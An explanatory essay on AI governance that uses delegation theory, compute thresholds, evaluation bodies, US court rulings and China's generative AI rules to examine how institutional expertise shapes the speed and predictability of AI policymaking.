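# How institutional expertise shapes the speed and predictability of AI policymaking

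## What expertise, speed and predictability mean in AI policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, orders, standards and voluntary agreements by which governments try to influence how companies build and release AI systems. A growing part of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single frontier model can draft a contract, write software and search other people's software for security flaws, so unlike a medicine or an aircraft, it doesn't fall under any one ministry. The frontier also moves, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed limit on size or training effort.

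Companies release new frontier models every few months, while a major statute usually takes years. *Send Them In*, a September 2026 commentary by Leicht, lists what happened during a single recess of the US Congress: experts issued dire warnings, swarms of AI agents hacked on their own, and an unreleased model made a mathematical breakthrough. Leicht argues that muddling through only works if there is time between surprises.

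Public bodies also often lack the means to test the AI systems they govern, or the power to act on the results. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its developer, Anthropic, decided on its own not to release the model widely. No regulator had the authority to require this.

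### Experts, politicians and lawyers

Governments can assign such decisions to different groups. In technocratic decision-making, people chosen for their technical knowledge lead and justify their decisions with evidence and standards. In legal-political decision-making, legislators, elected leaders, lawyers and courts lead and appeal to mandate, rights and procedure.

In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) describes technocracy as a form of representation in which voters entrust authority to experts, who use reasoning to determine the general interest. Technocracy puts responsibility ahead of responsiveness to voters' current wishes. Caramani contrasts it with populism, in which a leader claims to carry out the will of the people. The legal-political end of the range is broader than populism because it includes courts and procedures that frustrate popular leaders as often as they help them.

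Robert Kagan's account of the United States is the usual reference on lawyers' role in policymaking. Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "adversarial legalism" for policymaking and dispute resolution through legal contests that the parties and their lawyers dominate. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, an interview in The Regulatory Review, he contrasts this with the more hierarchical, judge-led legalism of continental Europe and traces the American version to a deep mistrust of bureaucracy. He calls litigation costly and very slow and would keep it to a minimum, but considers it essential when an agency issues a harmful rule without evidence. The threat of a lawsuit also makes officials keep closer to their statutes, which makes them rigid but should also make them easier to predict.

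No government is run entirely by engineers or entirely by lawyers. A legislature may pass a statute and leave the test methods to an agency of engineers, which then works under a mandate that politicians wrote and judges can enforce. The mix can differ from one decision to the next within the same government, so single decisions are a better unit to study than whole countries. The popular contrast between a China run by engineers and an America run by lawyers hides this variation.

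### Evaluations and compute thresholds

The expertise a rule requires depends a good deal on what triggers it. Pre-release evaluation, in which a government or outside body tests a model before it is widely available, requires a lot. Testers might instruct the model to break into a practice network, or try to get around its safeguards (specialists call such deliberate attacks red teaming). Testers need access to the model, computers to run it on, and enough experience to tell a real danger from an artefact of the test.

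Evaluating an AI model is separate from deciding how to act on the results. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing body for frontier models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. A budget cut could make it ineffective even if the law stayed the same.

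Officials need much less expertise to apply a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, which would take roughly 53,000 such chips a week at full speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ FLOP.

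Such a trigger is easy to verify because it is based on arithmetic. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins and calculate it before release, and the company that supplies the chips can check it without seeing how the model works. There is no standard way to measure it, but Heim and Koessler think this matters little as long as the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year.

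Training compute is a rough indicator of a model's capability. More compute tends to lower its prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to raise the risk, but each link is loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. According to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, and they usually need around 1% of the compute used in the original run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms have a similar effect, because each year they reduce the compute developers need to reach a given level of performance.

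A newer difficulty is that models can also gain capability after training by using more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that a capability that would otherwise need $10^{26}$ FLOP of training may need only $10^{24}$ if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. That amount of training is a tenth of the European threshold, and neither the European nor the former American threshold counts the computation used to produce answers.

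A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024 and gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. Many of those will be far from the frontier by then. Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits and recommend using the threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. Ansari, who is more critical, still keeps it as a "pre-screen". A body with few engineers can apply the filter, and developers can work out in advance whether it applies to them, but someone still has to examine the models it selects.

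### Where the expertise sits

Institutional expertise is the technical knowledge that a public body has through its own staff, routines and access to models, or can reliably get from outside. Where that knowledge is held matters as much as how much of it there is.

The most direct arrangement is to put specialists inside the body that decides. In drug regulation, for example, the agency whose scientists read the trial data also approves or refuses the drug. Few AI regulators can do this yet, partly because of pay. Von Knebel observes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that almost all the knowledge needed to govern frontier AI is inside the companies that governments want to regulate, and that those companies pay far better.

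Governments can instead set up an advisory or testing body that has no power. Advisory panels are quick and cheap to create but easy to ignore. Their membership can also bias the advice. Von Knebel's example is the European Union's expert group on AI ethics guidelines, which had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

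Expertise can also stay outside government, with companies or with the committees that write technical standards, and officials then rely on what these outsiders supply. Von Knebel warns of "information capture", in which a company selects the facts that a regulator sees and the regulator cannot check them. The American aviation authority allowed Boeing to certify parts of its own work, and von Knebel counts that arrangement among the causes of the 737 MAX disasters. Governments can partly remedy this by borrowing people from industry for a year or two, but the evidence on doing so is mixed. Some research finds that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, while other research finds that commissioners who later joined industry had become friendlier to it in their final year in office.

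An expertise-authority gap exists when the people who can assess a model have no power to make decisions about it, and those with that power lack the expertise to assess it. The Asia Society found such a gap in both Washington and Beijing in its 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. CAISI has the largest pool of civilian testing expertise in the US government and voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it can neither license a model nor stop its release. Its standing is also fragile. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The security agencies have far more political influence, but they were not designed to interpret a model's test results.

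The gap is different in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China has real power as a gatekeeper, because generative AI services must go through its filing system, but the Asia Society could not find a body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

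Some cases don't fit the idea well. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, which brings expertise and security authority much closer together in that field. The Asia Society was also explaining why talks between the two governments might stall, and it treats mistrust and rivalry as more fundamental obstacles than the gap. Its evidence establishes that the gap exists, but does not establish whether it slows domestic decisions or makes them erratic.

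A wider survey suggests that countries generally make rules before they develop the skill to test AI systems. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy a model. Secret testing would not appear in public information, so the figures may understate what some countries' security services can do.

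### Counting speed

People who call a government fast or slow are often measuring different things. Speed is easier to compare when three intervals are measured from the same event, such as an accident or the release of a model. The first interval ends when somebody competent produces a technical assessment. The second ends when an official text appears, such as a published bill or a signed order. The third ends when the text becomes binding and an authority can penalise someone for not complying.

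Timing each stage of policymaking separately shows whether a delay was political or technical. A total of about four years could describe a government that understood a problem within a month but took four years to legislate, which is a political delay, or one that legislated within a month but needed four years to learn how to test for compliance, which is a technical delay.

The method has weaknesses. Officials seldom name the event that prompted them to act, and choosing an early starting point makes any government look slow. Some decisions also skip a stage. A leader may sign an order without a published assessment behind it, and a voluntary agreement never becomes binding, so its third interval should be recorded as "never".

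### Judging predictability

Predictability is how well an affected party could have foreseen a decision's date, content and permanence. Four tests make this definition reasonably concrete, and existing law provides a benchmark for some of them.

One measure of predictability is whether policymakers kept to the dates they announced. Another is how far the final text departed from the draft. American courts apply a similar test to agency rules, requiring the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. *Is the Agency Following the APA*, from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, explains this as a rule that affected parties "should have anticipated" from the notice. The doctrine doesn't apply to statutes or presidential orders, but the same comparison makes sense for any text with a public draft.

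The third test is whether the government reversed the decision, and how soon. A withdrawal after three weeks surprises more people than a repeal that a candidate promised throughout a campaign.

The last is notice, the time between a rule's publication and the date it becomes binding. US agency rules normally need at least 30 days. Guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, cites a World Trade Organization committee's understanding that technical regulations affecting trade should normally have six months or more, unless waiting that long would defeat the regulation's purpose. Governments will often claim this exception when a rule concerns a dangerous AI model.

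The faster of two governments can also be the less predictable one, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a new AI model helps intruders shut down the cranes of a container port. Four days later, Country A's transport minister bans AI software from all ports, starting at midnight, and lifts the ban after three weeks. In Country B, a national laboratory studies the attack, parliament consults on a draft law, and the law takes effect on the date announced at the outset.

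| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to technical assessment | None made | 5 months |
| Time to official text | 4 days | 20 months |
| Time to binding effect | 4 days | 32 months |
| Announced dates | None given | Held |
| Final text against draft | No draft | Nearly identical |
| Reversal | After three weeks | None |
| Notice | A few hours | 12 months |

A port operator in Country B would know the month in which the change would take effect and could plan for it, but would spend almost three years exposed to models that had improved several times since the attack. The operator in Country A got a response within the week but could not prepare for it or for its withdrawal.

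The tests leave out the reasons for a decision, which also help people foresee the next one. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained that weeks after the US government restricted two Anthropic models, it had still not explained what triggered the restriction or why it ended. He wants clear answers about who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse. He also proposes a ladder of responses, in which a government agrees in advance on a severity scale for model risks and attaches a set action to each level. With such a ladder, Country A could have acted in four days and surprised few people, provided someone in its government knew how to score the model.

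## Why expert knowledge can speed up, slow down or steady a decision

A legislature that can't judge an AI system can hand the decision to a body that can. Political scientists call this delegation and describe it as a trade-off in which the legislature gains knowledge but gives up some control, because the better-informed body may want something different. Scholars developed most of the theory long before frontier AI, by studying the US Congress and its agencies. They wanted to explain who decides, so the theory's implications for speed and predictability have to be inferred.

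Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a firm that can make a component or buy it. Congress can settle the details of a policy in its own committees, where members trade favours and few are specialists, or delegate them to an agency. They use airline safety as an example of a subject suited to delegation, because it is technical, politicians get little credit when planes don't crash, and Congress and the president want much the same thing. Tax is technical too, but the power to grant tax breaks is so useful to legislators that they write tax law themselves in great detail. In these respects, preventing a catastrophic AI accident looks like airline safety, while deciding which companies may sell their models abroad looks more like tax.

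### The delegation model

In the formal version of the theory, the result of a policy is the policy plus a shock that the legislature cannot foresee:

$$y = x + \omega$$

Here $x$ might be the strictness of a testing rule, and $\omega$ might be what its drafters didn't know about the AI models it would apply to. The shock $\omega$ averages zero. The legislator wants the outcome $y$ to be 0 and suffers a loss of $y^2$, so one large miss hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

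A legislator who knows nothing about the shock can do no better than set $x = 0$. The result is then $\omega$, and the expected loss is the variance of the shock, $\sigma^2$. An informed agent sees the shock before choosing. If the agent would like the result to be $b$ instead of 0, it sets $x = b - \omega$ and gets exactly $b$ every time, which costs the legislator $b^2$. Delegation therefore pays when

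$$b^2 < \sigma^2$$

Suppose the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. Its variance is the width of the range squared, divided by 12, which gives 36/12 = 3. An agent with a bias of 1 causes the legislator a loss of 1, which is less than the variance, so the agent is worth using. An agent with a bias of 2 causes a loss of 4 and is not worth using. If a jump in AI capability doubles the range, to between −6 and 6, the variance rises to 144/12 = 12 and both agents are worth using, even though their biases have not changed.

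The same agents pass and the same ones fail if the loss is measured by distance rather than squared distance. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) measures it this way and uses the same equation for results. With this measure, the expected loss without an agent is 1.5 in the narrow range and 3 in the wide one.

The informed agent keeps the result constant at $b$ by changing the policy every time the shock changes. The ignorant legislator never changes the policy, so the result varies with the shock. A company has to comply with the policy, $x$, so it can find the expert regulator less predictable than the legislator, unless it can see the same shock and knows how the regulator will respond. AI developers often can see the shock because they built the models.

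Legislatures can give agencies limited discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the example of a farm law that lets an agency set price supports only between 60% and 90% of a benchmark. Political scientists call the gap between what the legislature wanted and what the agency does "bureaucratic drift", and *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter, treats limits on discretion as a way to counter it.

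Limiting the agent's choices can make even an agent with a bias of 2 worth using in the narrow range. Suppose the legislator lets it choose any policy between −1 and 1. When the shock is above 1, which happens a third of the time, the agent gets its preferred result and the legislator loses 4. The rest of the time, the agent chooses the upper limit, the results are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the legislator's average loss is 4/3. The overall expected loss is about 2.22, compared with 3 if the legislator decides alone. For evenly spread shocks like these, the best limit on each side is half the range minus the bias, so it widens as uncertainty grows.

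| Range of shock | Agent's bias | Loss with no agent | Loss with a free agent | Best limit on policy | Loss under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 to 2 | 0.78 |
| −3 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 to 1 | 2.22 |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 12 | 1 | −5 to 5 | 0.89 |
| −6 to 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | −4 to 4 | 3.11 |

Real statutes look much like this. Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992. On average, 28% of a law's major provisions delegated authority to the executive branch. Nearly four-fifths of the laws included rulemaking requirements, and half set time limits. Such constraints also help affected parties, because they know the range of choices open to the agency even if they don't know which one it will make.

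### Loosening the assumptions

The simple model gives the agent perfect knowledge, at no cost and with no delay. All three are doubtful for frontier AI.

A jump in capability strengthens the case for relying on experts only if they understand the jump. If an agency understands only part of the shock, the legislature loses $b^2$, the square of the agency's bias, plus the variance the agency could not explain. Suppose the shock has the wide range, with a variance of 12, and the agency's tests explain a third of that variance. The remaining variance is 8 and a bias of 2 adds 4, so the legislature loses 12, the same as it would have lost with no agency.

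How quickly the agent works matters at least as much. Suppose a new shock arrives every six months, roughly as new AI models do, and the legislator has an agent with a bias of 1. If the agent needs one month to work out each shock, the average loss falls from 12 to about 2.8. If it needs five months, the loss is still about 10.2, because the next shock arrives only a month after the agent finishes. Rapid AI development therefore raises the value of expertise but shortens the time for which any particular finding is useful.

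The legislator also needs to know the agent's bias. Industry capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, makes this uncertain. In the narrow range, the legislator should delegate to an agency with a bias of 1, but if there is a one-in-four chance that industry has captured the agency and pushed its bias to 4, the expected loss is 4.75 and the legislator should keep the decision. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a safeguard that takes legislators little effort, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight: legislators wait for affected groups to complain. In AI, the best-informed of those groups are the developers, who will complain loudly about a rule that is too strict but have little reason to mention one that is too lax.

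Expertise may not be the main reason legislators delegate to agencies. In *Delegating for Trust*, Stiglitz asks why Congress, if it wants knowledge, doesn't build up its own. He suggests that legislators may delegate because agencies must follow open procedures and give reasons, which makes their decisions more credible. If he is right, delegation should improve predictability even when the agency knows little more than Congress does, and a highly expert body that works in secret would miss most of the benefit.

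### Why officials learn

Gailmard and Patty ask why an official would become an expert, which the discussion so far has taken for granted. Learning takes effort, part of what an official learns is useful only in that job, and the private sector pays better. In their two-period model, some officials care only about pay ("slackers") and others care about policy ("zealots"). Zealots learn if they expect to keep the job and to be rewarded with some discretion over policy once they know enough. Slackers don't value that reward, so they never learn and soon leave.

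As a hypothetical example, ignoring anything the official gains in the first period, suppose future control over policy is worth 10 to an official, staying in government means giving up 3 in pay, and learning the subject takes effort worth 5. With a secure job, the official gains 7 by learning and staying, which is more than the effort of learning. With an even chance of losing the job, the expected gain falls to 3.5, so learning isn't worth it. Low discretion has the same effect because it reduces the value of future control.

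The model has two possible outcomes. In what Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", the legislature grants no discretion, nobody learns, and everyone leaves. Under "politicized competence", the legislature grants discretion, and the zealots become experts who bend policy somewhat toward their own views. Neutral experts, who learn a great deal and then carry out the legislature's wishes, appear only if officials and legislators already agree. In the earlier algebra, a legislature that wants knowledge has to accept some $b$.

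A leader who overrules technical staff, or removes the head of an agency without warning, may get a faster decision but then have fewer people able to inform the next one.

It is uncertain how far this theory applies to AI. Someone who can test a model for cyber capabilities can take most of that skill to a company, so they have a reason to learn it whether or not the government rewards them. Gailmard and Patty's theory requires only part of the expertise to be specific to the job, but the smaller that part is, the more the problem becomes keeping people. CAISI, the American testing body, is also hard to explain with the theory because it has a large pool of experts despite its lack of power and insecure leadership. Access to unreleased models may be a reward in itself, or the experts may not have left yet.

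### Legislatures that write the details themselves

A legislature can also keep control by writing a longer, more detailed law. Ireland, for example, passed a precise statute on sexual harassment, while Germany's left much more open to interpretation. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, explain such differences partly by conflict between politicians and officials. The further apart their goals are, the more reason politicians have to control officials through statutory detail. Huber and Shipan also cite the legislature's capacity to write detailed, constraining laws. Writing them takes skilled staff and time, so a legislature with more of both can leave less to the agency.

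A detailed AI statute is therefore weak evidence that the legislature understands the technology. A legislature with excellent lawyers and no engineers will probably write long provisions on procedure, penalties and appeals, and borrow a single technical number, such as a compute threshold. Companies can plan around that number, but if it goes out of date, the legislature may need to pass another law to change it.

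Reliance on courts also produces more detailed laws. *Legislating for Litigation* examines major US regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008 and compares the parts that depend heavily on civil lawsuits with those that don't. Congress gave the lawsuit-dependent parts more than twice as much attention in hearings and wrote them in about twice as much detail. It was also much more likely to give an agency rulemaking power in those parts, so it was using courts more to supplement agencies than to replace them. Farhang (2021) links the pattern to party polarisation and divided government, which have led Congress to favour designs that limit presidential and bureaucratic power. A long statute could therefore result from Congress's distrust of the president and agencies rather than from its own capacity.

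### Reasons to wait

Experts sometimes slow a decision because they know how uncertain a new technology's effects are. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) gave this problem its usual name, the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, a government can still change how it develops but can't foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is difficult.

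A scientific adviser who focuses on the first half of the dilemma will tend to recommend more study. That advice can be sound, depending on how hard the rule is to change. In the earlier example with a wide range of shocks, the expected loss is 12 a year under an uninformed rule and 1 a year under an informed one. If a rule written today would stay fixed for four years, the total expected loss is 48. Waiting a year and then writing an informed rule reduces this to 3 plus the loss in the unregulated year, so waiting is better if that year's loss is below 45. If the government can instead act now and revise the rule after a year, the total loss from acting is 12 + 3 = 15, and waiting is better only if the unregulated year's loss is below 12. Easy amendment removes much of the case for delay, though it also gives companies a rule that they know will change.

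Collingridge came to a similar view. He thought it hopeless to try to predict social effects well enough in advance, and looked for ways to keep technologies correctable after mistakes. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised his own dilemma, and identifies the assumptions about time, knowledge and power that it depends on. At least two of these hold less well for frontier AI. Pre-release evaluation is meant to provide some knowledge early, while the developer can still hold a model back. The early stage also keeps recurring, because each new model brings capabilities that nobody has yet built a business on. The dilemma applies fully once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

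### What courts add

A court that can strike down a rule is a veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal stops a decision. American agencies face many veto points under Robert Kagan's adversarial legalism, the lawyer-driven style of policymaking described earlier. Even before anyone sues, an agency that expects a challenge gathers more evidence and answers more objections, which lengthens the time to an official text. A judge may then suspend the rule during the case, which lengthens the time to binding effect, and an agency that loses may have to start again.

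While a lawsuit over a rule is open, companies don't know whether to spend money on complying. Once the highest available court has ruled, they have an answer that an agency can't easily undo. A new company may also be able to challenge a decades-old rule, because the US Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that the six-year period for challenging a federal regulation starts when the regulation injures the person suing.

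The bigger change that year came from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishermen objected to paying for the observers that a federal agency required on their boats, and the fisheries statute did not make clear who should pay. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

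The ruling left agencies with considerable power. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and courts then check that the agency stayed within those limits and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to agencies on many questions of fact. Suppose a statute required tests for any AI model that posed a "serious cyber risk". Before 2024, courts would normally have upheld an agency's reasonable definition of that phrase. Now a judge would choose the best reading, unless Congress had told the agency to define it. The agency's tests would still carry weight on factual questions, such as whether a particular model can break into a particular network.

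*Loper Bright* probably makes it slower and riskier for American agencies to stretch older statutes to cover AI. Its effect on predictability is less obvious, because *Chevron* also allowed agencies to change their interpretations of a statute. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, adopted strict "net neutrality" rules for internet providers in 2015, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, mostly following changes of president. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the 2024 rules. Providers had little certainty before that decision, but they now have a reading of the statute that the next commission can't simply reverse.

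### Predictions to test

The theories don't add up to a single forecast, and several of them conflict.

1. After a jump in AI capability, governments should hand more decisions to technical bodies, because greater uncertainty makes a biased expert worth using. They should do the opposite if the experts don't understand the jump either, or if control of AI has become as politically valuable as control of tax.
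2. Bodies with their own testers should produce technical assessments sooner. The same bodies may take longer to reach an official text, because their staff can see what the tests failed to settle. Measuring the two intervals separately would show whether both are true.
3. Expert-led decisions should keep to announced dates and resemble their drafts, if open procedure is what delegation mainly provides. Their technical content should nevertheless change more often than that of a statute, since experts steady the results by adjusting the rules.
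4. Testing bodies with no power and insecure leadership should lose their experts. If such bodies keep their experts for years, Gailmard and Patty's account is a poor guide to AI.
5. Legislatures with more staff, or with less trust in the executive, should write longer AI laws. These should be easier to foresee at first and need amending sooner. To tell capacity from distrust, one would have to compare well-staffed legislatures that trust their executives with poorly staffed ones that don't.
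6. Where companies can easily sue, rules should take longer to become binding, and abrupt reversals by officials should be rarer. Reversals by judges should be more common, so the total number could go either way.
7. Since *Loper Bright*, American agencies should rely less on old, ambiguous statutes when they regulate AI. Congress could respond with express grants of discretion. If it passes nothing, presidents will have more reason to use orders and voluntary agreements, which are quick to make and just as quick to withdraw.

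## China's rules on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days earlier, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had finalised a regulation that already covered most kinds of generative AI. The CAC decided that this regulation wasn't enough and wrote another, which took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the CAC found the older regulation inadequate. That regulation grew out of concern about deepfakes (images, audio or video faked by AI) and relied on visible labels, which suit a fake video better than a page of text. It also left out AI services that run offline.

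The CAC published a draft of the new rules on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. The CAC and six other agencies signed the final version on 10 July, the date on the copy in Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). It was published on 13 July (day 225) and took effect on 15 August (day 258). The date of the government's first technical assessment is harder to establish because the CAC consults its experts mostly in private.

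These figures somewhat overstate the CAC's achievement. The Communist Party's Central Committee had called for rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT's release, so officials could reuse much of their earlier work. Agencies can also issue this kind of regulation without a vote in the legislature.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

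The two texts differ a good deal. They are available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft (April) | Final measures (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
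| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
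| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No amounts, but regulators can suspend a service |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes give false answers, and in 2023 no company could guarantee that its model wouldn't. A single false answer could have put a company in breach of the draft, whereas the final text requires the company to show that it took effective steps.

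Under the narrower scope, a laboratory can develop a model, or a company can use one internally, without following the measures. The draft is less clear on this point in Chinese than in DigiChina's English translation, and one can read the Chinese as covering development only when it leads to a public service. The exemption may therefore have clarified the rules as well as narrowed them.

Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Companies now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and a new clause allowed the CAC to block foreign services that didn't comply.

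The CAC accepted comments on the draft until 10 May. According to FPF's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, industry participants and legal experts also gave their views publicly. Sheehan describes scholars, companies and policymakers arguing about how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. The economic climate favoured the companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2022 to early 2025 China's "Catch-Up Era", when the government loosened restrictions to boost growth.

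The public debate doesn't show which argument produced which change, but the list of signatories may help explain the changes. The CAC issued the draft alone. The final version, which says much more about promoting the technology, was also signed by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found a similar pattern in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The final text of those rules added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, most likely because the antitrust authority had joined as a signatory.

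### How a company gets a model approved

The measures rely on the algorithm registry, which the CAC created in 2021. In this government database, companies describe how they train and deploy their algorithms.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China must first decide whether the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define the phrase, but it would be hard to argue that a general-purpose chatbot open to the public falls outside it.

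The company then checks its training data. The measures require it to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and, in most cases, get consent to use personal information. It must also screen the data for prohibited content, much as it tests the finished model.

For that test, the company asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, gives "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination as examples, and both correspond to prohibitions in the measures. The model must answer at least 90% of the questions "correctly".

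The measures leave the pass mark and question bank to technical standards, as Chinese regulators often do with such details. Companies, researchers and officials help to shape these standards, mainly through Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

Finally, the company files its results. It gives the registry the sources of the training data and a self-assessment of the algorithm's *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security. Once the CAC accepts a filing, it publishes a shortened version. Each filing covers one algorithm, so some companies have had to submit more than five filings for a single app.

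Under the 2021 and 2022 rules, companies had ten working days after starting a service to notify regulators by filing its details. Generative AI services came to need approval through filing before they could launch, and the Asia Society describes filing as the main clearance mechanism for them. Some of the first applicants waited several months for a decision. Other companies moved to industrial uses of AI after seeing the requirements.

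Despite the delays, the best Chinese models could compete with American ones by early 2025. Sheehan attributes this mainly to research talent, capital and computing power, and doesn't credit the regulation. It is impossible to know how much sooner Chinese developers might have caught up without it.

### "Small, fast, flexible"

Chinese officials describe their approach to AI rules as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They regulate one group of applications at a time, issue a rule early, and replace or extend it when it proves inadequate. Much of the detail goes into standards, which are easier to revise.

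An early attempt to regulate faked media was rough. In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. By November, the CAC and two other agencies had issued a regulation requiring labels on faked audio and video. Sheehan calls it a probable "slapdash response" to the public outcry, and it was vague about which applications it covered. Three years later, the deep synthesis regulation, which the CAC finalised just before ChatGPT's release, set out the labelling duty more fully. The 2023 measures just require providers to label images and video according to that regulation.

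The registry has a similar history. Scholars proposed it in 2020 and 2021, possibly with a New York City scheme in mind, and the CAC included it in the rules on recommendation algorithms. The next two regulations required companies to use it.

| Regulation | Draft | Signed | In force | Days from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 186 |
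| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 347 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 |

The generative AI measures moved fastest, which fits the idea that ready-made tools save time. But the urgency that ChatGPT created probably mattered at least as much. The CAC already had the registry when it drafted the deep synthesis rules, and those still took almost three times as long.

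Officials gained experience as well as tools. When the CAC first met companies in 2022 to discuss their algorithms, its representatives reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so the companies used metaphors and simplified language. Since then, regulators and companies have met often to work out test procedures and review the results. Sheehan finds that regulators now understand the technology much better and that enforcement has become "far more streamlined and reasonable". He gives no approval times from before and after, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

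This fits Gailmard and Patty's theory that officials learn when they have secure jobs and some discretion over policy. The CAC had plenty of discretion, and the same man has led it since 2018. The case also suggests that a regulator doesn't need much expertise at the start if companies need its approval to launch and so have to keep explaining their work. However, the CAC mostly learned how to test for content from those meetings.

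### Is this technocracy?

The head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department and holds a post in the party commission that oversees the CAC. These party posts tie him closely to the party's control of information.

Content control also explains why China regulated recommendation algorithms first, when few people in international AI policy were discussing them. The party had turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in 2017 because algorithms rather than editors were choosing what people read. The academics Zou and Zhang likewise find that the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

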